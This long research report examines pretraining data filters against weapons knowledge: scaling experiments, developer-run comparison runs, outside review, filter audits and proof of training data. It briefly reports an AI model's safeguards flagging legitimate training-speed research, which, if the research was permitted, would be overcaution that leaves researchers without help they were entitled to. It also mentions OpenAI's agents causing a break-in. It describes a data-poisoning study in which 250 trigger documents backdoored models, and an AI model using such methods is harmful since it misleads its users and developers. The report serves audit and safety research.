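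*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared web text selected for its educational value with less selective web text. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the educational text raised accuracy by 5 points in models with 240 million weights but lowered it by 4.4 points in models with 1 billion. On science questions it helped by a similar amount at both sizes, which is encouraging for filters aimed at scientific facts. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion weights and found that the ranking of data treatments depended on the scale and on the resources available. *DataDecide* (2025) compared models trained on 25 collections of text. The better of two collections at 150 million weights was still better at 1 billion about 80% of the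 time, and none of eight curve-fitting methods predicted the better collection more accurately for the same computation.

Another problem is that dangerous text is rare. Suppose that one document in every 10 billion tokens explains some dangerous technique, and that a filter misses a tenth of these documents. The 36 billion tokens used to train Rathi and Radford's largest models would probably include none of the missed documents, while 20 trillion tokens would include about 200. The filter would therefore appear to work perfectly in small runs, even though a model trained on the larger dataset would learn the technique.

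The filter may also get worse relative to the model. Rathi and Radford labeled documents with Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than anything they trained. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to label its documents. When Rathi and Radford added random mistakes to their token labels, even a small increase in the error rate greatly reduced the slowdown. These ladders also all end with pretraining, while frontier developers then use a great deal of reinforcement learning. During that stage, a model could work out on its own some of what the filter removed.

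A ladder is better for comparing methods, such as token and document filtering, than for certifying a model. A ladder that stops at 7 billion weights cannot show that a frontier model is below a danger threshold, because the small models are all far below that threshold with or without a filter.

Early in 2026, O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic lacked the computing power to work out scaling laws for filtering but hoped to do so in the second half of the year. They do not appear to have published such a study by early December. When Maiwald and colleagues reviewed the work on scaling in October, they cited only experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues.

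Money is the main obstacle to extending a series of training runs to larger models. At $2 an hour for an H100, one run with a hundredth of Grok 4's training computation would cost about $7 million, and a filtered and unfiltered pair about $14 million. The pair would cost roughly 30 times the value of the contract that paid for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*, and the results would still have to be extrapolated across a hundredfold increase in computation to reach Grok 4's scale.

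## Could developers run the experiments on outsiders' behalf?

The $14 million pair of runs would take about 2% of the computation used to train Grok 4. A company that trains models of Grok 4's size could run the experiment itself, on its own data, and let outsiders check the result. Defenders of audit access want this arrangement, but their opponents object that the company would still control the experiment.

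### What a developer would save

A developer can run the experiments with its real corpus, filter and training code, which outsiders can't get even with a bigger budget. If OpenAI trained a small pair of models this way, they would differ from its released models mainly in size, whereas EleutherAI's models also differ from OpenAI's in data and filter.

Having developers run the experiments saves limited computation, because a run like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 16,000 H100-hours whoever does it. A developer may pay less per hour, and it can sometimes use models it was already going to train for half of a comparison. Companies commonly train a series of small models to plan a large one. If those models use the filtered data, the developer only has to add an unfiltered model at each size. It has to plan these additions in advance, because a year later the corpus and the code will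 have changed and the old models will no longer make a fair comparison.

Training a second full-sized model for comparison roughly doubles the training cost. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic called the cost of training two separately filtered frontier models prohibitive, but it was discussing two finished products, and a comparison model doesn't need to be prepared for customers. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, so the missing comparison model for gpt-oss would have cost about as much as such an attack.

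Staff time is probably the larger saving. An outside group has to assemble a corpus, negotiate for chips and get training software working across hundreds of them. Geodesic had about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026, yet its Manifund appeal said "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck". It asked for $450,000 for six months, mostly to pay three researchers. O'Brien has said computing power is the obstacle to working out scaling laws for filtering. Both can be true, because half a million dollars buys about 15 runs the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which is plenty for a team of three but far too little for a series of runs approaching frontier scale.

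AI agents are reducing the staff time that outsiders need. O'Brien writes that he and his colleagues have had success spending about an hour on a detailed plan for Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model, and then leaving much of the work to it. But Fable's safeguards flag some of his attempts to make training run faster, and he then has to use a weaker Claude model. He doesn't yet know how much this will slow him down. So outsiders who want to check Anthropic's claims may depend partly on Anthropic's view of which AI research its models should assist.

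Running the experiment inside the company still takes some staff time. Outsiders have to design and check the comparison, and the company's engineers have to carry it out. Wei's remark that more research might have improved Anthropic's filters suggests that researchers' time was scarce there too.

The remaining argument for having developers run the experiments is that the filtered text is dangerous. Most of what a weapons filter removes is public, but a file containing all of it would save an attacker the work of finding it. That is a good reason not to copy the removed documents to an outside supercomputer, but a weaker reason to oppose outside training in general, since EleutherAI built its filter and its collection of dangerous papers without any company's files. Developers could also use the risk of misuse as a respectable excuse for withholding evidence.

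### What the developer would still control

Because the developer would still choose the filters, it could reach the wrong conclusion simply by trying too few. Suppose that one in five reasonable filter designs would work well. A developer that tries three unrelated designs and then gives up has an even chance of finding nothing:

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

After ten designs, the chance of finding nothing falls to about 11%. A developer could truthfully say "We tried filtering and it didn't work" in both cases. In practice, one team's designs tend to be similar, so if the first fails, the others probably will too. The real chance of missing a good filter is therefore higher than the formula gives.

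Selection can also make a useless filter look good. If each useless filter has a 5% chance of appearing to work on a noisy test, a developer that tries ten of them has a 40% chance of at least one apparent success:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Which mistake is more likely depends on which result the company wants. A company about to release an open model would like its filter to work. A company that sells access to a closed model, and has already built classifiers to screen the model's answers, may prefer to find that filtering isn't worth doing. Even honest researchers can bias the findings if they look harder for errors in results they dislike.

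New alternatives also keep appearing. Some earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text made models harder to train to behave well afterwards, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that token-filtered models responded to refusal training better than unfiltered ones. A company that rejected filtering in 2025 because it expected trouble with refusals would have been reasonable, but its concern would not have applied to this method.

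Even when a developer publishes its research, outsiders may be unable to build on it. Geodesic Research complains that *Teaching Claude Why*, a related Anthropic study, doesn't give enough detail for anyone to replicate it. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an outside assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether the results are released. Two recent collaborations show how much this influence varies.

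### METR's review of OpenAI's tests

Before OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to imitate an attacker, it asked three outside reviewers to criticise its methods: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned in the same way. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. METR then sent 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent.

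The review improved the experiment. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added more relevant training to the simulated attack, using o3 to insert errors into real laboratory procedures and training gpt-oss to find them. METR could influence the experiment because it saw the plans before the main runs.

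But OpenAI would consider only reviewers' recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and were ones it could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the rules had also covered mitigations, which include data filters. Under the final rules, a reviewer had no obvious way to ask OpenAI to train a second version of a model without the data filter. The deadline alone would not have ruled this out, since about 500 H100s could have trained a second copy of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in two and a half weeks.

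METR writes that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The section of OpenAI's model card on outside reviewers gives only combined figures: 11 of 22 recommendations adopted, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three. For example, it declined to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one because it expected little gain.

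The urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed concerned the standard for judging the results. METR had asked what score would put a model in OpenAI's "High" category of dangerous capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tested the model well, but not whether the results met a standard OpenAI had set in advance.

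METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. METR says it didn't change its conclusions but did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. It was in METR's discussion of the missing criteria, the subject on which METR was least satisfied. Because METR disclosed the removal, readers know that something is missing, but not what the differences were. OpenAI kept a similar right to redact when three outside researchers investigated a break-in by its agents in 2026, as Goyal and colleagues describe.

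This review covered fine-tuning, so it provides no direct evidence about how OpenAI would handle an outside request for new pretraining runs. It does show that reviewers can improve one experiment even when they can't require another experiment they think is missing.

### A joint experiment on poisoned data

Outsiders have played a larger part in other pretraining experiments. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute together trained 72 models to study poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change how a model behaves. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean millions of documents for a large model. The 2025 team tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require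 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They planted 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random places in the data. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text.

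| Weights in model | Training tokens | Models trained | Estimated H100-hours for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 27 | 900 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 27 | 10,500 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 37,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 127,000 |

The estimates in the last column use the six-operations rule and the same chip speed as before. They add up to about 175,000 chip-hours, roughly two and a half times as many as the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* used. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost would be $350,000. Anthropic says earlier poisoning studies were small because of the cost of computing.

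One hundred documents were too few to poison any of the models reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models trained on the usual amount, but the extra text did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The result suggests that the percentage of dangerous text a filter removes may be a poor measure of how well it works. If a few hundred documents can teach a large model something, a filter that catches 99.9% of dangerous text may still miss enough to teach it. But the 250 documents all taught the same simple association, while a weapons filter has to keep out many different facts. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the model would still produce gibberish after realistic post-training.

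The division of labour is the most relevant part for checking developers' claims. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute ran the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Javier Rando of Anthropic then designed and conducted the 72 runs, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. A developer's researcher therefore tested an idea that came largely from outsiders, using runs that few outside groups could have paid for, and the finding appeared under everyone's names.

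The British researchers could also check the pattern without Anthropic. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute took Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned text mixed in. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The experiment was possible because EleutherAI had published Pythia's code, its intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training software.

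Anthropic had little reason to prefer either answer in this collaboration. Poisoning threatens every developer that trains on public web pages, the company had not told the public that 250 documents were harmless, and the result didn't oblige it to change a product. A joint study of whether Anthropic was right to give up on filtering would be a harder test of the same arrangement, because the company might prefer one answer. Souly and colleagues decided not to release code or data that might help attackers, so outsiders can't simply rerun the experiment on the 13-billion-weight models.

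### Safeguards against a one-sided experiment

A developer could register the design before training begins, listing the filters, model sizes, tests, number of runs, and the results that would count as a filter failing. This makes it hard to change the tests or stop early after a disappointing score. But outsiders have to be able to see the plan, and OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds were no use to METR. METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share any update with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on it. A company could still try an experiment privately and then register the version whose outcome it likes, and an auditor would need the company's computing records to detect this.

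Outsiders could choose some of the filters, so that the developer doesn't test only a crude one. Training one unfiltered model and five filtered ones at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would take about 96,000 H100-hours, less than 5% of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. A well-designed experiment can still fail if the developer runs it carelessly, and O'Brien's experience with replacement documents shows how a small decision can change the result. Outsiders would therefore need either to see the code and be able to ask for a second attempt, or to have one of their own people work on the run with some of an employee's permissions. *Let's have more partial insiders* recommends arrangements of this kind.

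If the developer releases both models, as in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, other people can try tests the developer didn't think of or didn't want to run. A company could do this with small models at little risk, though it might worry about revealing something about its data. With a frontier model, releasing the unfiltered version would give attackers the knowledge the filter was supposed to keep from them, so outsiders would have to test it on the company's machines. Neither arrangement proves that the two models differ only in their data.

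A contract requiring publication would stop a developer from withholding an unfavorable result. It would have to cover every registered run, set a deadline and let someone other than the developer decide which details are too dangerous to publish. Under such a contract, OpenAI could not have removed METR's passage merely because it considered the draft confidential.

With all four safeguards in place, a developer would struggle to rig or hide a comparison. It could still refuse to take part, or agree only to experiments it expects to go well, unless a law or an important customer forced it to do more. Outsiders also can't ask a developer to test a filter that nobody has invented yet. Glarou and Jaggi's method of mixing in training steps that make a model worse at medical text came from small runs they were free to design themselves. A company is unlikely to do a run for every hunch an outsider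 has, most of which will be wrong. A developer's own experiments can show at most that none of the filters on a published list did well enough, and outsiders who train models can add to that list.

### How the comparison with drug trials works and where it fails

In the United States, pharmaceutical companies also pay for the trials of their own drugs and usually run them. Few people think the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must run its own trials before anyone can believe a drug works. A company sends the FDA its plan before it begins and enters most later-stage trials in a public register. When it applies for approval, it hands over the data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians redo the important analyses. Inspectors visit hospitals to compare the company's data with the patients' records. The law also requires sponsors to post the results of many trials, generally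 within a year, though they have often missed the deadline.

In some ways, training runs are easier to check than drug trials. A company can train the same model again, but a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The company can also keep both models and test them years later with better methods.

But the FDA gets to see the data because it can keep a drug off the market. No American agency has to approve a language model before its release, so an AI company that declines to share its records loses much less. The FDA's inspectors can also look at records written by doctors who examine the patients and don't work for the drug company, while a training run takes place entirely on machines the AI company controls, and its own software writes every log.

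The comparison with drug regulation is weakest for claims that a safety measure failed. Drug regulators are organised to catch companies that exaggerate how well a product works. When a company abandons a disappointing drug, the FDA doesn't ask whether a different dose would have succeeded, because the company normally has a strong incentive to find one that would. But an AI company that finds filtering expensive may be glad to stop looking for a better filter. An agency modelled on the FDA would know how to examine Anthropic's report that a filter reduced dangerous knowledge by a third, but it would have no established procedure for checking Wei's statement that better filtering wasn't worth pursuing.

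## What can an auditor check with the data, the filter and the checkpoints?

An auditor who can inspect a developer's data, code, logs and saved models can check much of a filtering claim without training anything. Suppose a company says it removed weapons-related text from its corpus, leaving 10 billion documents, and that its model knows less about weapons as a result. The auditor has to find out which filter the company ran, what weapons-related text it missed, how much harmless text it removed, and how it affected the model.

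### Which filter ran

The filter a company describes may not be the version it used on the final corpus. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents in one study. The auditor therefore asks for the code, the threshold and the logs, and repeats the filtering on a random sample of the raw documents. If the results match the company's records of which documents were kept and removed, the company probably used the version it supplied.

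A small sample is often enough. The stricter and looser thresholds in *Deep Ignorance* disagreed on 2.94% of the documents in the later training stage. Suppose a company reported the stricter threshold but had used the looser one. An auditor who repeated the filtering on 100 random documents would find at least one disagreement 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0294)^100 ≈ 0.95

This check works only if the company kept the raw text, including the documents it removed. The auditor also has to trace every source of text through the process, because a company might add licensed journals or machine-written documents after filtering. Finally, the auditor needs separate proof that the records are genuine.

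### What the filter left behind

Next, the auditor looks for dangerous documents that the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study this problem for any search that picks documents out of a large collection, such as a search for evidence in a lawsuit. They prove that reading only the documents a search picked out can't establish an upper limit on how many it missed. For example, a filter could flag exactly the same documents in two corpora, even if the unflagged documents were all harmless in one and all dangerous in the other. An auditor who reads only flagged documents can't tell the two corpora apart, and Chen and colleagues' check had this weakness.

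The auditor should therefore draw a random sample from the text that the company kept. If a share p of that text is dangerous, the chance that n random documents include no dangerous one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the auditor reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing dangerous, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. Across the whole corpus, that allows:

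3/10,000 × 10 billion = 3 million dangerous documents

If one of the 10,000 documents turns out to be dangerous, the limit rises to about 4.7 million.

To show that fewer than 1,000 dangerous documents remain in the data, an auditor would have to read about 30 million documents and find no dangerous ones. At two minutes each, that would take a million hours. Even a limit of 1,000 may be too high, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could teach a large model a simple association.

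Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of documents an auditor must check grows with the size of the corpus divided by the number of misses the audit is meant to rule out, even if the auditor chooses each document based on the earlier ones. Suppose an audit should wrongly pass a bad corpus at most 5% of the time and correctly pass a clean one at least 95% of the time. To rule out 1,000 misses among 10 billion documents, the auditor would have to check at least 9 million documents on average when the corpus is clean. This result applies to audits that assume nothing about where the dangerous documents are.

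These figures also hold only if reviewers never overlook a dangerous document. If they recognise only 80% of them, the limit of 3 million rises to about 3.7 million. A language model could read far faster than people, but the auditor would then need to know how often it misses dangerous documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also reports that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so a reviewer who judges each document as a whole may pass a long veterinary manual that contains one dangerous page.

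The company must also settle on its filter before the auditor draws the sample. If the company sees which documents the filter missed and repairs it, the auditor needs a new sample, because the repaired filter may catch the documents the auditor found but still miss others like them.

### Searching where danger is likely

An auditor can get a much tighter limit by running a second classifier over the 10 billion kept documents and sampling only from the 10 million (0.1%) it ranks as most suspicious. If 10,000 random documents from this group are all harmless, the same formula gives a limit of at most 3,000 dangerous documents in the group, compared with the earlier limit of 3 million for the same amount of reading.

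That limit covers only the suspicious group. To extend it to the whole corpus, the auditor has to assume that the classifier put a certain share of the remaining dangerous documents there. The result depends heavily on that share:

| Share of the missed documents in the suspicious group | Upper limit for the whole corpus |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 3,300 |
| 50% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 |

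Without this assumption, concentrating on suspicious text weakens the guarantee. Suppose the auditor reads 5,000 documents from the suspicious group and 5,000 from the rest, and all are harmless. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for divided samples then gives a limit of about 7.4 million harmful documents in the whole corpus, compared with 3 million for a simple random sample of the same size. The rest of the corpus is so large that reading fewer documents from it raises the limit more than reading extra suspicious documents can lower it.

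The auditor can test the assumption by hiding known dangerous documents in a copy of the corpus and checking how the classifier ranks them. If 300 hidden documents all land in the suspicious group, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of documents like those would land there too. But the hidden documents have to resemble the ones the filter missed, which may be unusual, such as badly scanned tables or forum posts full of slang. The documents that Claude wrote for Chen and colleagues' tests probably didn't resemble the missed ones.

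The second classifier should also differ from the company's in its training examples and preferably in its design, since similar classifiers tend to miss the same text. The design of the company's filter can suggest which documents to check first. In *Deep Ignorance*, 91.58% of the documents in the main training stage, roughly 370 million, passed the blocklist and went into the corpus without any further check. A dangerous document that avoided the listed terms would be among them, so an auditor of that filter should start there with a classifier that doesn't depend on keywords.

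### A second detector at work

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a filter in this way, though for faces instead of weapons. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its makers ran a face detector called SCRFD over the images so the download software could blur faces. Hong and colleagues ran a different detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD found none.

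The researchers looked at those 1,445 images themselves. They found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face at all in 234. Scaled up to the whole collection, this gives:

854/100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

Their published range is 100 to 119 million. With the second detector, they didn't have to look through the other 98,555 images, but their figure is a minimum because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed. The makers of CommonPool had found that Rekognition detects about 94% of faces. If it also detected 94% of those that SCRFD missed, the true total would be about 117 million. But most of the missed faces were very small, and the images were darker on average. Both detectors probably miss such faces, so the total may be higher than that.

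An audit for weapons text would be harder. Dangerous documents should be far rarer than the faces SCRFD missed, which were in nearly one image in a hundred. Anyone can recognise a face, but it may take a specialist to tell a hazardous protocol from a routine one. Hong and colleagues also didn't need permission, because the collection was public.

### What the filter threw away

An auditor can measure false alarms by reading a sample of the removed text. This is easier than finding misses, because there is less removed text to search and false alarms are usually common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a second check of 975 web documents that a harmfulness classifier had rated severe. The second check rated only 2.7% of them severe and 61% harmless. Typical false alarms were website registration records, safety data sheets and source code. A company that filtered with such a classifier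 could truthfully report removing many documents rated severe, even though most of them were harmless.

False alarms matter most when a company says it gave up on filtering because the filter removed too much science. If many of the removed documents are ordinary immunology that a better classifier would have kept, the loss may reflect the company's tools more than any limit of filtering. The company has a stronger case if nearly all of the removed documents are useful to both scientists and weapon-makers.

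Tice and colleagues deliberately accepted that their filter would flag some harmless documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did. They write that their keyword filter is probably unsuitable for training a commercial model. An auditor would need to know whether a company had made the same choice before treating its losses as typical.

### Searching data without reading it

Companies may refuse to let outsiders read their training data. In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying private data, describes an experiment in searching training data without seeing it. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK AI Security Institute had contributed a non-public collection with many mentions of certain biological agents.

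The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its private content. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it through OpenMined's PySyft software. EleutherAI could then review the program, ask for changes or approve it to run on the real data. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents.

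The program looked for three fairly harmless agents that stood in for dangerous ones. It used a standard keyword method that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection as a whole. Because the team knew which documents it should find, it could measure how well the search worked:

| Search term | Flagged documents that were correct | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
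| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The experiment showed that an outsider can learn whether a private corpus contains a subject without reading it, but a filter audit needs more than a yes or no answer. The keyword search missed 43% of the documents on influenza, so it would be a poor way to show that a filter had caught nearly everything. The team chose this method only as an illustration, and a better classifier could run in the same way. But in a real audit nobody would know in advance which documents the search should find, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy on their own data first. The experiment's training set was also about 50,000 times smaller than a corpus of 10 billion documents.

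The developer keeps a good deal of control under this arrangement because it sees what the auditor is looking for, runs the program and inspects the results before releasing them. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators need stronger assurance that their program ran as written and on the promised data.

Secure enclaves could solve part of this problem. An enclave is a sealed environment on a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and issues a signed certificate of which software it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Security Institute supplied biology questions. Both sides used public stand-ins, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but the set-up could keep the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute. The evaluation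 took under two hours. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a newer version in which the enclave runs nothing until both sides have reviewed and approved the code. The side hosting the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

The trial tested a model, but an auditor could use the same method on training data. The auditor would load a secret classifier, the company would load its corpus, and the enclave would return only the counts. The company then couldn't tune its filter to the auditor's classifier. However, the certificate would show which program ran, but not whether the company had loaded its real corpus. Someone would still have to read the suspicious documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under confidentiality agreements.

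### Four levels of assurance

A deeper audit allows an auditor to make more of these checks. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level and length | Access | Methods | Cost | Ready (estimated January 2026) | What it can't detect |
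|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; written statements about training | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden training runs; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate: months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; subsets of the training data | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use; extensive attacks | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
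| 3, high: several years | All models and training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; searching for undisclosed training; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised chips |
| 4, very high: continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice | Checks of the hardware; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

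At level 1, the auditor sees none of the training data and relies on the company's statements about how it trained the model. At level 2, the auditor gets subsets of the data, and at level 3 all of it. With a subset, the sampling calculation works only if the auditor draws the documents at random. If the company picks them, finding 10,000 harmless documents is evidence only about those 10,000. Brundage and colleagues say that level 2 auditors assume the areas they sample are representative. An auditor who wants to put an upper limit on how much a filter missed would need the right to draw the sample, even if the company never hands over the whole corpus.

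The levels also differ in how well they protect against a company disclosing only the experiments it likes. At level 3, the auditor should detect large undisclosed training runs, but Brundage and colleagues' example covers only runs above an agreed size. A threshold meant for frontier models would probably miss runs as small as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Only level 4 is meant to reveal relatively small hidden runs.

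None of the methods listed for the four levels includes commissioning a new training run. The closest are fine-tuning an existing model and studying its checkpoints, along with a recommendation that auditors have enough computing power for "re-runs", which is listed beside evaluations and verification. Level 3 gives auditors the authority to examine anything, but that does not obviously include ordering an experiment. Cost can't be the whole reason for leaving out new training runs, because at $2 a chip-hour, one more run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit.

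### Testing the models with and without a comparison run

If the company also trained a matching model without the filter, the auditor can measure what the filter did. The auditor first compares the two runs' settings, the amount of text in each and the documents that replaced the removed ones, because a difference in any of these could produce a false result. The auditor then repeats the company's tests on both models and adds others that the company didn't choose, such as practical laboratory problems, questions on related areas of biology, and attempts to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. Using the same tests on both models makes it less likely that a badly designed question will be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

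Checkpoints from throughout both runs make the comparison stronger. Scores rise and fall during training, and a company could pick the moment when the gap looked largest. An auditor who tests the two models at ten matching points can see whether the gap is steady. If the company repeated either run, the auditor should test the repeats too, to find out how much models trained the same way differ by chance. If the pair is much smaller than the released model, the auditor still has to extrapolate from the smaller models to the released one.

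Without an unfiltered twin, the auditor can confirm that the filter ran, estimate what it missed and test whether the released model has the dangerous knowledge. But the auditor can't establish that the filter is the reason the model lacks that knowledge. The company should claim only that it filtered the data and that the model does badly on certain tests. An older unfiltered model from the same company can't substitute for the twin, for the same reasons that o4-mini was a poor comparison for gpt-oss.

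An auditor with access to the removed documents can use a partial substitute, continued pretraining, which Wallace and colleagues suggested but did not try. The auditor could have the company train one copy of the filtered model on the removed text and another on the same amount of ordinary biology text. If only the first copy got better at weapons questions, the filter had probably kept useful information out of the model. If neither improved, the result would be inconclusive. The experiment creates a more dangerous model, so it would have to stay on the company's machines.

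Even a clear result wouldn't show how much the filter had lowered the model's ability, because a model may learn more or less from documents concentrated at the end of training than from the same documents spread through trillions of tokens.

A missing comparison run matters just as much when a company says that filtering failed. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had run its experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and an auditor could answer that from the company's computing records. If the records contained no matched pair of training runs, one with the filter and one without, the auditor could report that the company had no direct evidence of failure. But somebody would have to train the missing model to find out whether the filter would have worked.

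## Can a training record be proved genuine without repeating the whole run?

An auditor who has examined a developer's corpus, filter logs and checkpoints still needs evidence that they come from the released model's training run. A company could filter one corpus, show it to the auditor and train on another. Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level relies on records that would reveal this kind of tampering.

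*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines this problem precisely. A developer claims that certain data produced certain weights, and a verifier has to decide whether that is true. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in training order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. A good procedure almost always accepts an honest transcript and almost always rejects a false one, however much computing power the developer used to forge it.

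In proof of learning, an older and easier problem, someone who claims to own a model has to show that they trained it. A thief gains little from a forgery that costs as much as training a model, so the procedure only has to stop cheaper forgeries. The harder problem, which Choi and colleagues call proof of training data, involves a developer that might be willing to spend much more to hide its data.

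A government that checked every model by repeating its whole training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Even then, a verifier who got slightly different weights couldn't be sure whether the developer had lied, because the same code and data don't produce exactly the same weights twice. Chips round off their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

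### Retraining a few segments

Both difficulties shrink if the verifier repeats only short stretches of the run. The verifier loads one checkpoint, W₀, trains it on the data that the developer lists for the next segment, and compares the result, Ŵ₁, with the developer's next checkpoint, W₁:

distance = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / [½ × (‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)]

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is the distance between the two endpoints, and the bottom is the average distance training moved the weights. If training moved the weights 10 units both times, endpoints 0.5 units apart give a result of 0.05, which rounding might explain. Endpoints 6 units apart give 0.6, and the developer probably did something it didn't declare. To choose a tolerance, the verifier can retrain the same segment several times and see how much the results vary.

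The verifier also has to read the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a developer could submit "training" code that ignores the usual calculations and copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Rerunning that segment would reproduce the checkpoint perfectly.

### Testing for text the model has just trained on

Retraining is too expensive to do for every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test. They found that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure it as:

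M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Held-out text is similar material that the developer kept out of training. For each document in a segment, M should jump between the checkpoint before the segment and the one after it. If the developer made up the second checkpoint, M should not jump. Membership inference on a finished model has to detect the same effect long after most of it has faded.

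The test also limits how much of the listed data the developer could have skipped. The verifier ranks the held-out documents by the size of their jumps and marks the bottom 10%. Few documents that the model trained on should fall below that mark, but about 10% of any skipped ones should, because they are no different from held-out text. Let κ be the share of documents that the developer skipped, and let a be the share of the trained documents that fall below the mark. Then:

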